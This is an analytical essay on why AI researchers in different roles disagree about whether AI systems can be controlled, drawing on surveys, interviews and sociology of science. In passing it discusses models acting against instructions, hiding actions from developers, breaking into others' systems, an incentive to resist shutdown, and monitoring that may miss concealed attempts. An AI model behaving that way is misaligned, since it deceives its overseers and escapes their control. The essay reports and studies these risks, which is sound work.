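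Recent recruits to AI safety may hold more varied views about control than those who joined a decade ago. A stigmatized career attracts mainly people with strong beliefs, while a fashionable one also attracts people who want an interesting job. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, academics long regarded the field as fringe. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to the kind people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", but she now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Asya thinks that many more people came to the field through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter it directly.

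Even experienced professionals find it hard to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and other fields. They called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. People who are only mildly worried about AI may give up.

### Who leaves frontier companies

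Departures can widen the gap in beliefs between companies and outside organisations in the same way. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 researchers, 30 of whom doubt that AI systems can be controlled, and a group of non-profits has 40 researchers, 24 of whom share that doubt. If ten doubters and two others leave the company for the non-profits, the share of doubters falls from 30% to 23% at the company and rises from 60% to 65% at the non-profits. The gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 43, again without anyone changing their mind.

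Some researchers have left frontier companies for non-profits. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI until 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Others have joined or started another company. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI before they founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. Moves like these can make researchers' beliefs differ more between two companies without changing the average across frontier companies.

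A researcher who resigns over safety may still believe that the control problem is solvable, and leave because their employer isn't trying hard enough to solve it. Leike objected that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Others, like Hinton, leave so that they can speak freely. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is somewhat easier to interpret, because he gave a probability of extinction.

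Researchers who stay at an AI company do not necessarily believe that AI can be controlled. Those who doubt it may have good reason to stay if they expect the company to build advanced AI with or without them and think they can do more good inside. Evan Hubinger was still leading alignment research at Anthropic when he gave an estimate of extinction risk similar to Coxon's.

Departures could also change the minds of those who remain. A team that loses its sharpest critic hears fewer objections, and its members may grow more confident. A respected colleague's resignation might instead convince them that the danger is serious. A company could test whether remaining staff changed their minds by surveying the same people anonymously before and after several resignations. If average confidence rose but no individual became more confident, the rise would be due to who left.

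### Who answers surveys

Even if people in every role held the same beliefs, a survey could find a gap between roles if doubters in one were more likely to answer than doubters in another. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security also chose whom to invite, which was a further source of selection.

Company staff are often underrepresented in surveys of experts. This was true of industry researchers in the AI Impacts survey and of people from leading companies in the 339-person forecasting panel. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers with papers at two machine learning conferences. The 20% who responded were more likely to work in academia and had fewer citations than those who didn't. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts on how to reduce AI risks, which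 received 76 responses from 303 invitations. People in industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who answered. That implies that about 6 of 52 people in industry replied (12%), compared with 31 of 114 academics (27%).

These figures show who is missing but not what they think. As in the AI Impacts survey, their absence would bias a comparison of sectors only if their views differed from those of the people who responded. This could happen if, for example, engineers who believe AI systems can be controlled stayed away because the questions seemed alarmist.

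Some people refuse to answer surveys because of their opinions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes an older survey about when machines will match human abilities, quotes a conference speaker who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The organisers worried that sceptics were staying away, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. The three who answered all expected human-level AI earlier than the average respondent in their group, which doesn't support the worry. But the other 25 did not answer, and they probably included the most determined sceptics.

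AI Impacts has better evidence that few people left its 2023 survey in protest. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none of them. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer something, and human extinction first came up on the third. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. Those who did respond gave higher estimates of extinction risk than other respondents, so their underrepresentation would make the field look slightly less worried than it is.

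If doubters in every role are more likely than others to answer a survey, the survey can understate the gap between roles. Suppose doubters among the 1,000 graduates in the example are three times as likely as others to answer. The survey would find 94% doubters in alignment research and 40% elsewhere. Both figures are too high, but the gap has shrunk from 65 points to just over 50, because the share of doubters in alignment research was already high and couldn't rise much further. Fear of an employer could have the opposite effect. If doubters at companies kept quiet while doubters at universities spoke up, surveys would show a gap between industry and academia even if researchers in both held the same beliefs.

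### Selection does not make a belief wrong

A person who studies the evidence carefully and concludes that control of AI is likely to fail has an excellent reason to become an alignment researcher. People sometimes dismiss alignment researchers because they probably believed AI was hard to control before they chose the job, but that doesn't make the belief wrong. Doctors who specialise in lung disease probably thought smoking was dangerous before they specialised, and they were right. The same defence applies to an engineer who joined a frontier company after concluding that developers could keep its systems under control.

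Selection weakens the argument from numbers. In the example, 83% of alignment researchers doubt control because of who entered the field. The figure would be 83% whether or not AI is controllable, so an outsider can learn nothing from it except that 200 of the 1,000 graduates had doubts to begin with. Those 200 graduates' opinion deserves extra weight if they had studied the arguments more closely than their classmates, and less if they had merely joined a student group with persuasive members.

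Selection can also affect research after people enter the field. Transformer quotes researchers who warn that people already worried about AI may read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour, particularly when they belong to a tight-knit group. They see this as a reason for more rigorous research. But many alignment researchers outside universities don't publish where sceptics would review their work. When the Montreal professor David Krueger asked some of them why, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

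*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct to deal with this. The paper draws on the study by Ahmed and colleagues and warns of a "monoculture" in which a community relies too heavily on trust and reputation. Researchers would have to document their work and share it publicly so that outsiders could challenge it. The code would not change who is in the field, but sceptics could check a result without trusting the people who produced it.

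### Beliefs before and after a move

Records of what people believed before and after they changed roles would show how much people choose roles that fit their beliefs and how much the roles change those beliefs. MATS is well placed to collect these records. It already asks applicants about AI risk, and in 2026 it put about 63 people on a waiting list in addition to the roughly 120 who received offers. The people on the waiting list came close to getting in, so comparing them with those who received offers would be more informative than using applicants in general.

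Suppose MATS asked everyone how likely people are to lose control of AI systems that outperform them at nearly every task. These invented averages show how the answers could separate the two effects.

| Group | On applying | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 40% | 50% |
| Waiting list | 38% | 43% |
| Other applicants | 25% | 30% |

Before the programme began, fellows' average answer was 15 points higher than other applicants', which would reflect selection. Fellows' average then rose by 10 points, while the waiting list's rose by 5 without the programme, perhaps because of the news, so the fellowship would account for the other 5. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of that 5-point difference would be about 2.3 points, so a study of this size could just detect it. MATS would have to keep the answers from its selectors, because applicants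 who want a place have a reason to give the answer they think the programme wants.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to this design. In 2019 they contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey and matched 49 people's answers across the two years. In 2016 this group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2062. In 2019 the group moved that date to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant because the group was so small.

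Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted that such machines would arrive in 2058, and a separate sample in 2019 predicted 2060. Averages like these can stay stable even when individuals change their minds, if newcomers with different views offset the changes. The matched answers are about when such machines will arrive, not whether people can control them, and they don't separate people who stayed in their jobs from any who moved.

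Zhang and colleagues could match answers from only 14% of the original respondents. If a new study lost people at the same rate and one in ten participants changed roles, it would need to start with about 7,000 researchers to end up with 100 who had changed roles.

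## Does hands-on work or study change what researchers believe?

Researchers who know the arguments about AI risk well tend to worry more than those who don't, and to be less confident that people could switch an AI system off. It is much less clear whether learning the arguments made them worry. When AI experts read short texts in an experiment, their opinions hardly changed.

Researchers can also learn by working with AI systems, but those who do this work don't always study the arguments about control, and those who study the arguments don't always do hands-on work. A training engineer may work on models for years without reading a paper about control, while a philosopher may know the arguments well but have never trained a model. Much of the theory about how hands-on work affects confidence comes from studies of other fields, such as missile guidance and physics.

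### Researchers who know the arguments

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about these impacts a lot or a great deal gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little.

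As with the other medians in this survey, the gap may be smaller than it looks. A median of 9% means that nearly half the group answered 10% or more. In a group with a median of 5%, the share who answered 10% or more could be 20% or 45%.

The gap also disappeared when respondents assumed that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Both groups then gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%, and those who had thought more gave extremely good outcomes a higher median, 15% compared with 10%. Their higher estimates of extinction may therefore come partly from a stronger belief that such machines will exist, rather than from more doubt about control.

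Field's survey asked more directly about control. Respondents rated how well they knew several terms from AI safety research, including "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

About 23% of respondents knew the term that well, so the 15% represents only three or four people. The percentages fit 3 of 20 people who knew the term and 27 of 66 who did not. The gap is a little over two standard errors, but much of it may come from the seven or so safety researchers in the sample. They probably all knew about scalable oversight from their work, and none of them appears to have agreed with the statement. Without them, the shares would be 3 of 13 (23%) and 27 of 66 (41%), a gap that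 chance could easily produce.

Knowing about instrumental convergence, the argument about self-preservation, made less difference. Of those who knew the term at least fairly well, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. That gap is only about one standard error.

Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though Field writes in the survey's abstract that only 21% had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term, so at least 37% knew a little about it and even more had heard of it. Many respondents also accepted the idea without knowing its name, since about half expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation.

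Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if worried people read more about alignment, or if expecting advanced AI soon made people both read more and worry more. Sceptics may also stop reading early. Someone who finds one paper on scalable oversight unconvincing has little reason to read ten more, and so won't count as familiar with the subject.

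### Trying to change researchers' minds

An experiment can avoid this problem by letting chance decide who reads what. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that focuses on other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which describes a dramatic near future
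- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison

Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Very different texts had similar effects, although readers found Russell's the most convincing. Two respondents complained that their text simply extended past trends, which is an objection to claims about what AI will be able to do rather than whether people can control it.

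Field thinks the result supports the idea that experts have firm worldviews. But the experiment could have missed a real effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points in their ratings, the standard error of the difference between two texts would be:

1.2 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.36

Two groups of readers would have to end up about 0.7 points apart on the five-point scale for the difference to be clear. Measuring how much each person changed could detect smaller effects, but an expert's views might not shift even that much after less than five minutes of reading.

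#### The Gates interviews

Longer conversations may have more effect. Field took the survey's statements from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of the researchers were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two major machine learning conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Researchers who rejected the second argument mostly thought that developers would not give AI objectives that created this incentive, or that oversight would prevent the problem.

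Five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 82 replied. Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said yes and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new in their work. Even if the other 15 researchers had all said no, about 43% of the 97 would have reported a lasting effect.

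These results suggest that conversation affects researchers more than a short text does, but they don't show that the conversations made researchers doubt that AI systems are controllable. The follow-up question required only a yes or no, so a researcher who came away reassured would have given the same answer as one who came away alarmed. Researchers may also have wanted to please their interviewer. There was no comparison group, so other events in those months could have influenced their answers.

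Some of the changes concerned whether AGI is possible. Of the 30 researchers who said at some point in the interview that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date by which it might happen. Gates found that researchers who worried about AI risk nearly always expected AGI to arrive eventually, so persuading someone that AGI is possible could remove one reason for not worrying about control.

Researchers who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more likely to accept the two arguments. Gates also found that researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. This is evidence against the idea that only people with little expertise in AI take the arguments seriously. But a researcher can be widely cited without having trained a large model, so the h-index is a poor measure of hands-on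 experience.

Academics and people in industry responded similarly to the arguments. An analysis of AI Impacts' 2022 data, which Gates used but did not check independently, found that people in industry were more worried than academics, including about humans being unable to control AI. The medians in the 2023 survey did not show that difference.

The two sides in the 2022 forecasting tournament argued for months and remained far apart. But they had positions to defend, while many of Gates's interviewees had probably never been asked to state one. An hour's conversation may change the views of undecided people more than months of debate change the views of people who have already made up their minds.

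### How closeness to a technology affects confidence

People who build a technology may know its weaknesses better than anyone. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the development of guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The engineers knew how many assumptions lay behind each figure for a missile's accuracy. For example, nobody could test a missile on the Arctic route it would take in a war, so the engineers had to estimate its wartime accuracy from flights elsewhere. Officials who relied on the missiles but did not produce the figures were more confident in the figures. Outsiders who distrusted the missile programme or preferred bombers also doubted them.

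MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, describes a pattern in which uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work. He calls it the certainty trough because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle. He rejects as too simple the expectation that people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it.

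Sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, calls a related pattern "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explains that science looks "more decisively perfect—or wrong" to people further from the work. Outsiders can therefore be more certain than insiders, whether they accept or reject a scientific claim.

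Collins's explanation is that experiments depend on skills that scientists cannot fully write down. If a second team fails to repeat a result, the result may be false or the team may have done the experiment badly, and insiders know how hard it is to tell which. Tests of AI systems raise a similar problem. If testers find no sign that a model would resist shutdown, the model may be safe, or the testers may have missed the conditions under which it would.

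#### Predictions for the three roles

Applying MacKenzie's and Collins's ideas to today's AI researchers requires deciding who is "close" to the technology. Training engineers are closest to the models, but alignment researchers are often closer to the evidence about control, because they design and test the methods meant to control models. A training engineer who relies on those methods is in the same position as an official who relied on the engineers' accuracy figures. The table shows how the predictions depend on who counts as close.

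| Role | Certainty trough, for AI models | Certainty trough, for control methods | Distance lends enchantment, for control methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Uncertain, as a maker | Confident, as someone who relies on others' methods | Fairly certain, for or against |
| Alignment researcher | Confident if they rely on models that others make, uncertain if they help make them | Uncertain, as a maker | Uncertain |
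| Outside academic | Confident if they rely on the models, doubtful if they distrust the companies | Confident if they rely on the methods, doubtful if they distrust them | Most certain, for or against |

An academic who develops control methods would belong with the alignment researchers. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) use "core-set" for the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy, often only about a dozen people. In the dispute over controllability, the core-set would include people at companies or universities who test whether models can evade oversight, but not most training engineers.

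Both ideas are about how certain people are, which is different from how worried they are. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, the median probability given to a drastic loss of value was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff. MIRI staff were far more worried, but the two groups were about equally uncertain if uncertainty is measured by how far each median was from the nearest certain answer, which was 30 points for MIRI and 26 for OpenAI.

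An average can also hide how certain people are. If one academic puts the chance of losing control at 2% and another at 98%, their average is 50%, the same as for two engineers who both say 50%. To test either idea, a survey would have to report how sure each person is. The 339-person forecasting panel did this for AI progress by asking for ranges.

The safety researchers strongly rejected Field's off-switch statement. This is consistent with both predictions, since even people who are unsure about the switch should reject a statement containing the word "always".

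#### When makers miss the flaws

Working closely with a model does not guarantee good judgment about it. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' shortcomings. Lahsen also found it hard to separate makers from users, partly because people at several places had helped to produce the models.

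The same distinction is hard to draw at AI companies. Hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and many of them then use it to write code for the next. An outside tester who has spent weeks trying to make a model misbehave might know much more about how it behaves when it works alone for hours than an engineer who improved its training data.

### Does the London survey support "distance lends enchantment"?

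O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their 2024 survey of AI researchers supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. The reported results don't establish this, because the team never compares how uncertain people are at different distances from the technology.

The survey asked how far each respondent's job involved AI, a rough measure of how closely they work with it. About 75% answered "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and 4.7% "slightly", and 32 people answered "not at all". But the paper does not compare these groups' opinions. The question also doesn't separate using AI from building it, so a doctor who uses AI to read scans all day and an engineer who trains frontier models could both have answered "mostly".

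O'Donovan and colleagues' main evidence is the wide range of hopes and fears that researchers expressed. But a group can have many different worries without its members being uncertain. For example, one researcher may be sure that AI will destroy jobs, while another is sure that it will spread misinformation.

The team's comparisons with the British public also don't fit the claim well, because the researchers, who are closer to AI, were less likely to be undecided. About 4% of researchers and 15% of the public gave no clear opinion on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Five percent of researchers and 25% of the public answered "don't know" when asked whether companies should need permission to train models on published text and images. This is only a loose test of Collins's idea, since many members of the public may know too little about AI to be enchanted or appalled by it.

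The survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, gives them somewhat more support. AI scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI, which could be the more complicated picture that Collins expects insiders to have. But a person can be certain that a technology is both useful and dangerous, so these answers don't measure uncertainty either.

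The London team's data could still provide a partial test. About 200 respondents said their jobs involved AI only slightly, enough to compare roughly with the 3,200 or so who worked mostly on AI. If distance from AI work makes people more certain, those 200 should have chosen "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" more often. The comparison would reveal little about frontier engineers or about control, because the survey did not identify those engineers and asked few questions about control.

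### Does watching models misbehave change minds?

Some researchers say that seeing AI improve changed their beliefs, but mostly their beliefs about its capabilities. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Company researchers interviewed in 2025 said they believed in fast progress because of their experience with successive models. Such experience can make the control problem seem more urgent without making it seem harder to solve.

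The evidence on whether AI misbehaviour changes researchers' beliefs is weaker. Several senior people at frontier companies warned in 2026 that current safety methods were inadequate, after a series of incidents in which models had acted against instructions or broken into other organisations' systems. Their statements show what they believed, but not whether the incidents had changed their minds. Evan Hubinger and others in alignment had chosen to work on the problem long before the incidents. Outside the companies, Kapoor and Narayanan still saw AI as a normal technology afterwards.

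People in different roles may also see very different amounts of misbehaviour from the same model. Suppose a model seriously breaks its instructions once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that a training engineer who gives it 1,000 tasks will see at least one failure is:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%

About nine in ten such engineers would never see the model fail, and might reasonably come to trust it. An alignment researcher who reviews the records of a million tasks would find about 100 failures, if monitoring caught them all. Both would have learned from hands-on experience but would still disagree about how well behaved the model was. They might agree if they saw the same records, so the effect of this kind of experience depends on what a company shows its staff as well as on their jobs.

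Two people who see the same incident may still draw different conclusions. How far it should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would be if control were going to succeed:

new odds that control fails = old odds × (chance of the incident if control will fail ÷ chance of the incident if control will hold)

Suppose an engineer and an academic both put the chance that control will eventually fail at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They then learn that a model has tried to hide its actions from its developers. Both think such an incident had a 90% chance of happening if control was going to fail. The engineer thinks it had a 60% chance even if control was going to hold, because early models often have faults that developers later fix. The engineer's odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.5, which raises the probability to 27%. The academic had thought of AI as a tool without goals and gives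 the incident only a 10% chance if control was going to hold. The academic's odds rise by a factor of nine, which raises the probability to 69%.

In this example, the person further from the technology changes their mind more because the incident surprises them more. An alignment researcher who had expected such behaviour for years might hardly change their mind. Researchers whose beliefs change little after an incident are therefore not necessarily stubborn, whether they believe AI systems are controllable or doubt it.

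An incident can also be reassuring. If developers catch a model hiding its actions and stop it, they learn that the model misbehaves and that their monitoring can work. An engineer may emphasise the successful monitoring, while an alignment researcher may wonder how many similar attempts nobody noticed. Counting detected incidents cannot settle that disagreement. Testers can make some progress by planting misbehaviour and measuring how much the monitoring misses, though a more capable model might hide its actions in ways the testers had not thought of.

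The 22 people in the 2023 adversarial collaboration recorded in advance what would change their minds, which gives researchers an unusual chance to check whether evidence from real systems does so. Asking them again now would show whether they responded to the events of 2025 and 2026 as they had predicted or found reasons to keep their old estimates.

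## Do pay, funding and reputation shape what researchers believe or say?

In several other sciences, researchers who work for industry see less danger in its products than university researchers do. Money may explain part of this difference, but companies also hire people who already trust their products. For AI, no published study appears to have compared researchers' shareholdings or funding with their beliefs about control. The argument that incentives influence researchers' views on control therefore relies on what each group stands to gain, a few episodes at AI companies, and evidence from other fields.

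### Changing a belief and changing what people say

An engineer who thinks AI will escape human control may keep quiet because they could lose their job for saying so. An incentive can also change the belief itself through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which people look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence. An engineer who has come to believe this way that AI is controllable is sincere, and would say the same in an anonymous survey.

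Anonymous surveys can therefore reveal hidden doubts but not motivated reasoning. If 20% of engineers express doubt about control under their own names and 40% do so anonymously, half of the doubters were keeping quiet. The survey can't show whether the other 60% reached their view by weighing the evidence fairly or because it suits them.

Owning shares gives an individual engineer little financial reason to hold any particular private belief. If a halt to AI development would halve the value of an engineer's $2 million in shares, the engineer would lose $1 million, but their private opinion has almost no effect on whether a halt happens. A public warning from the company's chief scientist might have a large effect, so senior staff have a stronger financial reason to watch what they say. But motivated reasoning doesn't depend on such calculations. People who doubt that AI can be controlled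 have to justify to themselves why they are helping to build it, which is uncomfortable, and they can avoid the discomfort by deciding that the problem is manageable.

### What each role stands to gain

People in all three roles have reasons to sound confident about control and reasons to sound doubtful.

| Role | Reasons to sound confident | Reasons to sound doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineer at a frontier company | Shares are worth more if customers and governments trust the product | Talk of dangerous AI implies powerful AI, which may attract investors |
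| Alignment researcher | Funders and employers want to see progress | Funders pay for the work because they think the danger is serious |
| Outside academic | Colleagues may ridicule talk of AI escaping control | Criticism of powerful companies attracts attention |

#### Company shares

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune reported that public shareholders would have almost no control over the company. A trust whose members cannot directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders control a majority of the votes on nearly everything else. Outside investors could not easily vote out leaders who warn about their own products, but they could sell their shares, which would make the staff poorer. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it.

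Training engineers and alignment researchers at the same company usually both own shares in it, so share ownership alone can't explain a disagreement between them. It might explain why both differ from researchers elsewhere.

#### Money for alignment research

Much of the charitable money for alignment research comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026), a platform for charitable funding, reports that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and recruitment into the field in 2025. One of its grants gives Redwood Research, a non-profit, more than $70 million over two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, gave roughly $30 million to AI in 2025, or 86% of its total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. A researcher who lost Coefficient Giving's confidence would have few other funders of that size to turn to.

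These funders have little reason to pay for work on a problem that does not exist or that nobody can solve. They therefore favour researchers who consider the danger serious but solvable over those who hold the most alarming view. A researcher who came to think that control was either easy or impossible would have a financial reason to keep quiet.

Some of the money also comes from the companies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They include Coefficient Giving and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier companies' industry body. One critic in the effective altruism community fears that donations from Anthropic's founders and staff will make this influence much stronger, favouring research that assumes alignment is solvable over campaigns against AI development.

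Pay is a weak explanation for why people enter alignment research, because many of them could earn more training models. It may help explain why they stay, since someone who has spent ten years on the control problem would lose much of the value of that expertise by concluding that the problem didn't exist.

#### Reputation at universities

Academics told Field and colleagues that talk of explosive AI progress could make them look foolish to their peers. That fear discourages warnings about such progress, but a professor can still win attention by accusing companies of recklessness or of exaggerating what they have built. Money for safety work now also reaches some of universities' best-known researchers. Manifund lists a $10 million grant from Coefficient Giving for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, is setting up. As such grants become more common,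 academics have more reason to take loss of control seriously, and ridicule may deter them less.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI once gave departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

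After the report, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company released most former staff from the promise and let them keep their equity.

Until then, the silence of former staff was weak evidence that they trusted OpenAI to control its models. Kokotajlo expected to lose a lot of money by keeping his freedom to speak, so his refusal is much better evidence that he sincerely held his views, though it doesn't show that they were correct.

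In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not protect these employees because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

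Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs. The group is too small to prove much, but this is the pattern we would expect if employment made staff more cautious about speaking.

Since January 2026, a California statute has forbidden frontier developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Many alignment researchers fit that description, but most training engineers do not. The statute does not protect interviews with journalists. If it encourages mainly alignment staff to speak up, outsiders could see a growing gap between the two roles even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

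Most people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 gave their names, but this may not mean that staff have become less afraid to speak, because employees who publicly agree with their leaders take a much smaller risk than Kokotajlo did.

### How to test an explanation that fits everything

Money or reputation could explain anything a researcher says about whether AI is controllable, so the statements themselves are not evidence that these motives drive opinion. An engineer might call AI controllable to protect the share price, or uncontrollable to advertise its power. A professor might sound calm for fear of ridicule, or alarmed to get attention.

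To test an incentive's effect well, researchers would have to predict its direction in advance, then compare people who differ in that incentive but in little else. They could compare employees who joined the same company at different times. Suppose two groups of engineers took the same job six months apart, and each engineer received $500,000 of shares on arrival. If the company's value tripled between the two dates, engineers in the earlier group now hold $1.5 million of shares each, while those in the later group hold $500,000. The groups have worked with nearly the same models and probably held similar views when they applied. If the earlier group were noticeably more confident in an anonymous survey that AI systems can be controlled, the difference would be hard to explain by selection or exposure.

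A list experiment could test whether people are afraid to speak, because it hides each person's answer even from those running the survey. Half of a company's staff would see four ordinary statements about work and say how many they agreed with, but not which ones. The other half would see the same four and a fifth: "I doubt that people will be able to control the systems this company is building." If the first half agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 40% of staff would share the doubt. A much lower figure from a direct question would show that people were hiding their doubt. The method needs many respondents, since even with 400 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the 40% estimate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

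Existing surveys of AI experts were not designed for such tests. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts and disclosed that some might work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. To limit the influence of individual interests, they collected the answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, so readers cannot compare any expert's answers with that expert's interests. Field asked about people's work but not their shares or grants. Survey researchers have interests too, and Field's funding came from the ERA Fellowship, an AI safety programme.

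### Toxicologists and the tests they distrust

Toxicologists give animals large doses of a chemical and have to judge what the results mean for people. AI researchers who test models in artificial scenarios face a similar problem. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic asked toxicologists about this in a survey published in 1992. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the same work by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports that 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public took part.

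Only 22% of the toxicologists in industry agreed that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans, compared with about half of those in universities and government. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated the question in Canada in 1993, where 150 of 490 toxicologists replied. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) did the same in Britain, with 312 replies from 857 people. Both surveys also asked about the general claim that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

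| Share who agreed | Industry | Government | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22% | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Canada: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42.1% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| Canada: animal reactions predict human ones | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Britain: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 29.7% | 35.2% | 39.3% |
| Britain: animal reactions predict human ones | 51.7% | 50.0% | 36.9% |

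The gap between industry and academia on the cancer question was 27 percentage points in the US, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian and British gaps are each less than two standard errors, so neither would be convincing alone, but all three are in the same direction.

Toxicologists in British industry trusted animal tests more than academics did, but not when the tests showed that a chemical was dangerous. Between the two statements, agreement fell by 22 points in industry and rose by 2 among academics. If we treat the two answers as independent, that 24-point difference is about two and a half standard errors. In Canada, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and 13 in academia. This is what we would expect from motivated reasoning, in which people apply a stricter standard to a method when its results are unwelcome. The toxicologists were answering a postal questionnaire from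 researchers, not defending a product in public, so many of them probably believed what they wrote.

Expertise could produce the same pattern. Of all the British toxicologists, 86% thought that animal cancer studies overstate the danger to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. Those in industry had done more product testing and may have seen more false alarms. Government toxicologists in Britain had no product to sell, yet their agreement also fell by 15 points.

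The groups also differed in other ways. Women made up 38% of the British academics but 23% of the industry toxicologists, and across the whole British sample women tended to see greater risks than men did. Slovic and colleagues warn in both reports that they could not separate the effect of an employer from these differences. The surveys also recorded each person's views only once, so they cannot rule out that toxicologists who already trusted chemicals were more willing to work for chemical companies.

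### Comparing scientists with the same training

If companies employ mostly engineers and universities employ more ecologists, a gap between employers may be a gap between disciplines. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, addressed this problem in a study of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers. But employer still mattered when they took field into account. Scientists in universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than business consultants and scientists in federal organisations or private laboratories.

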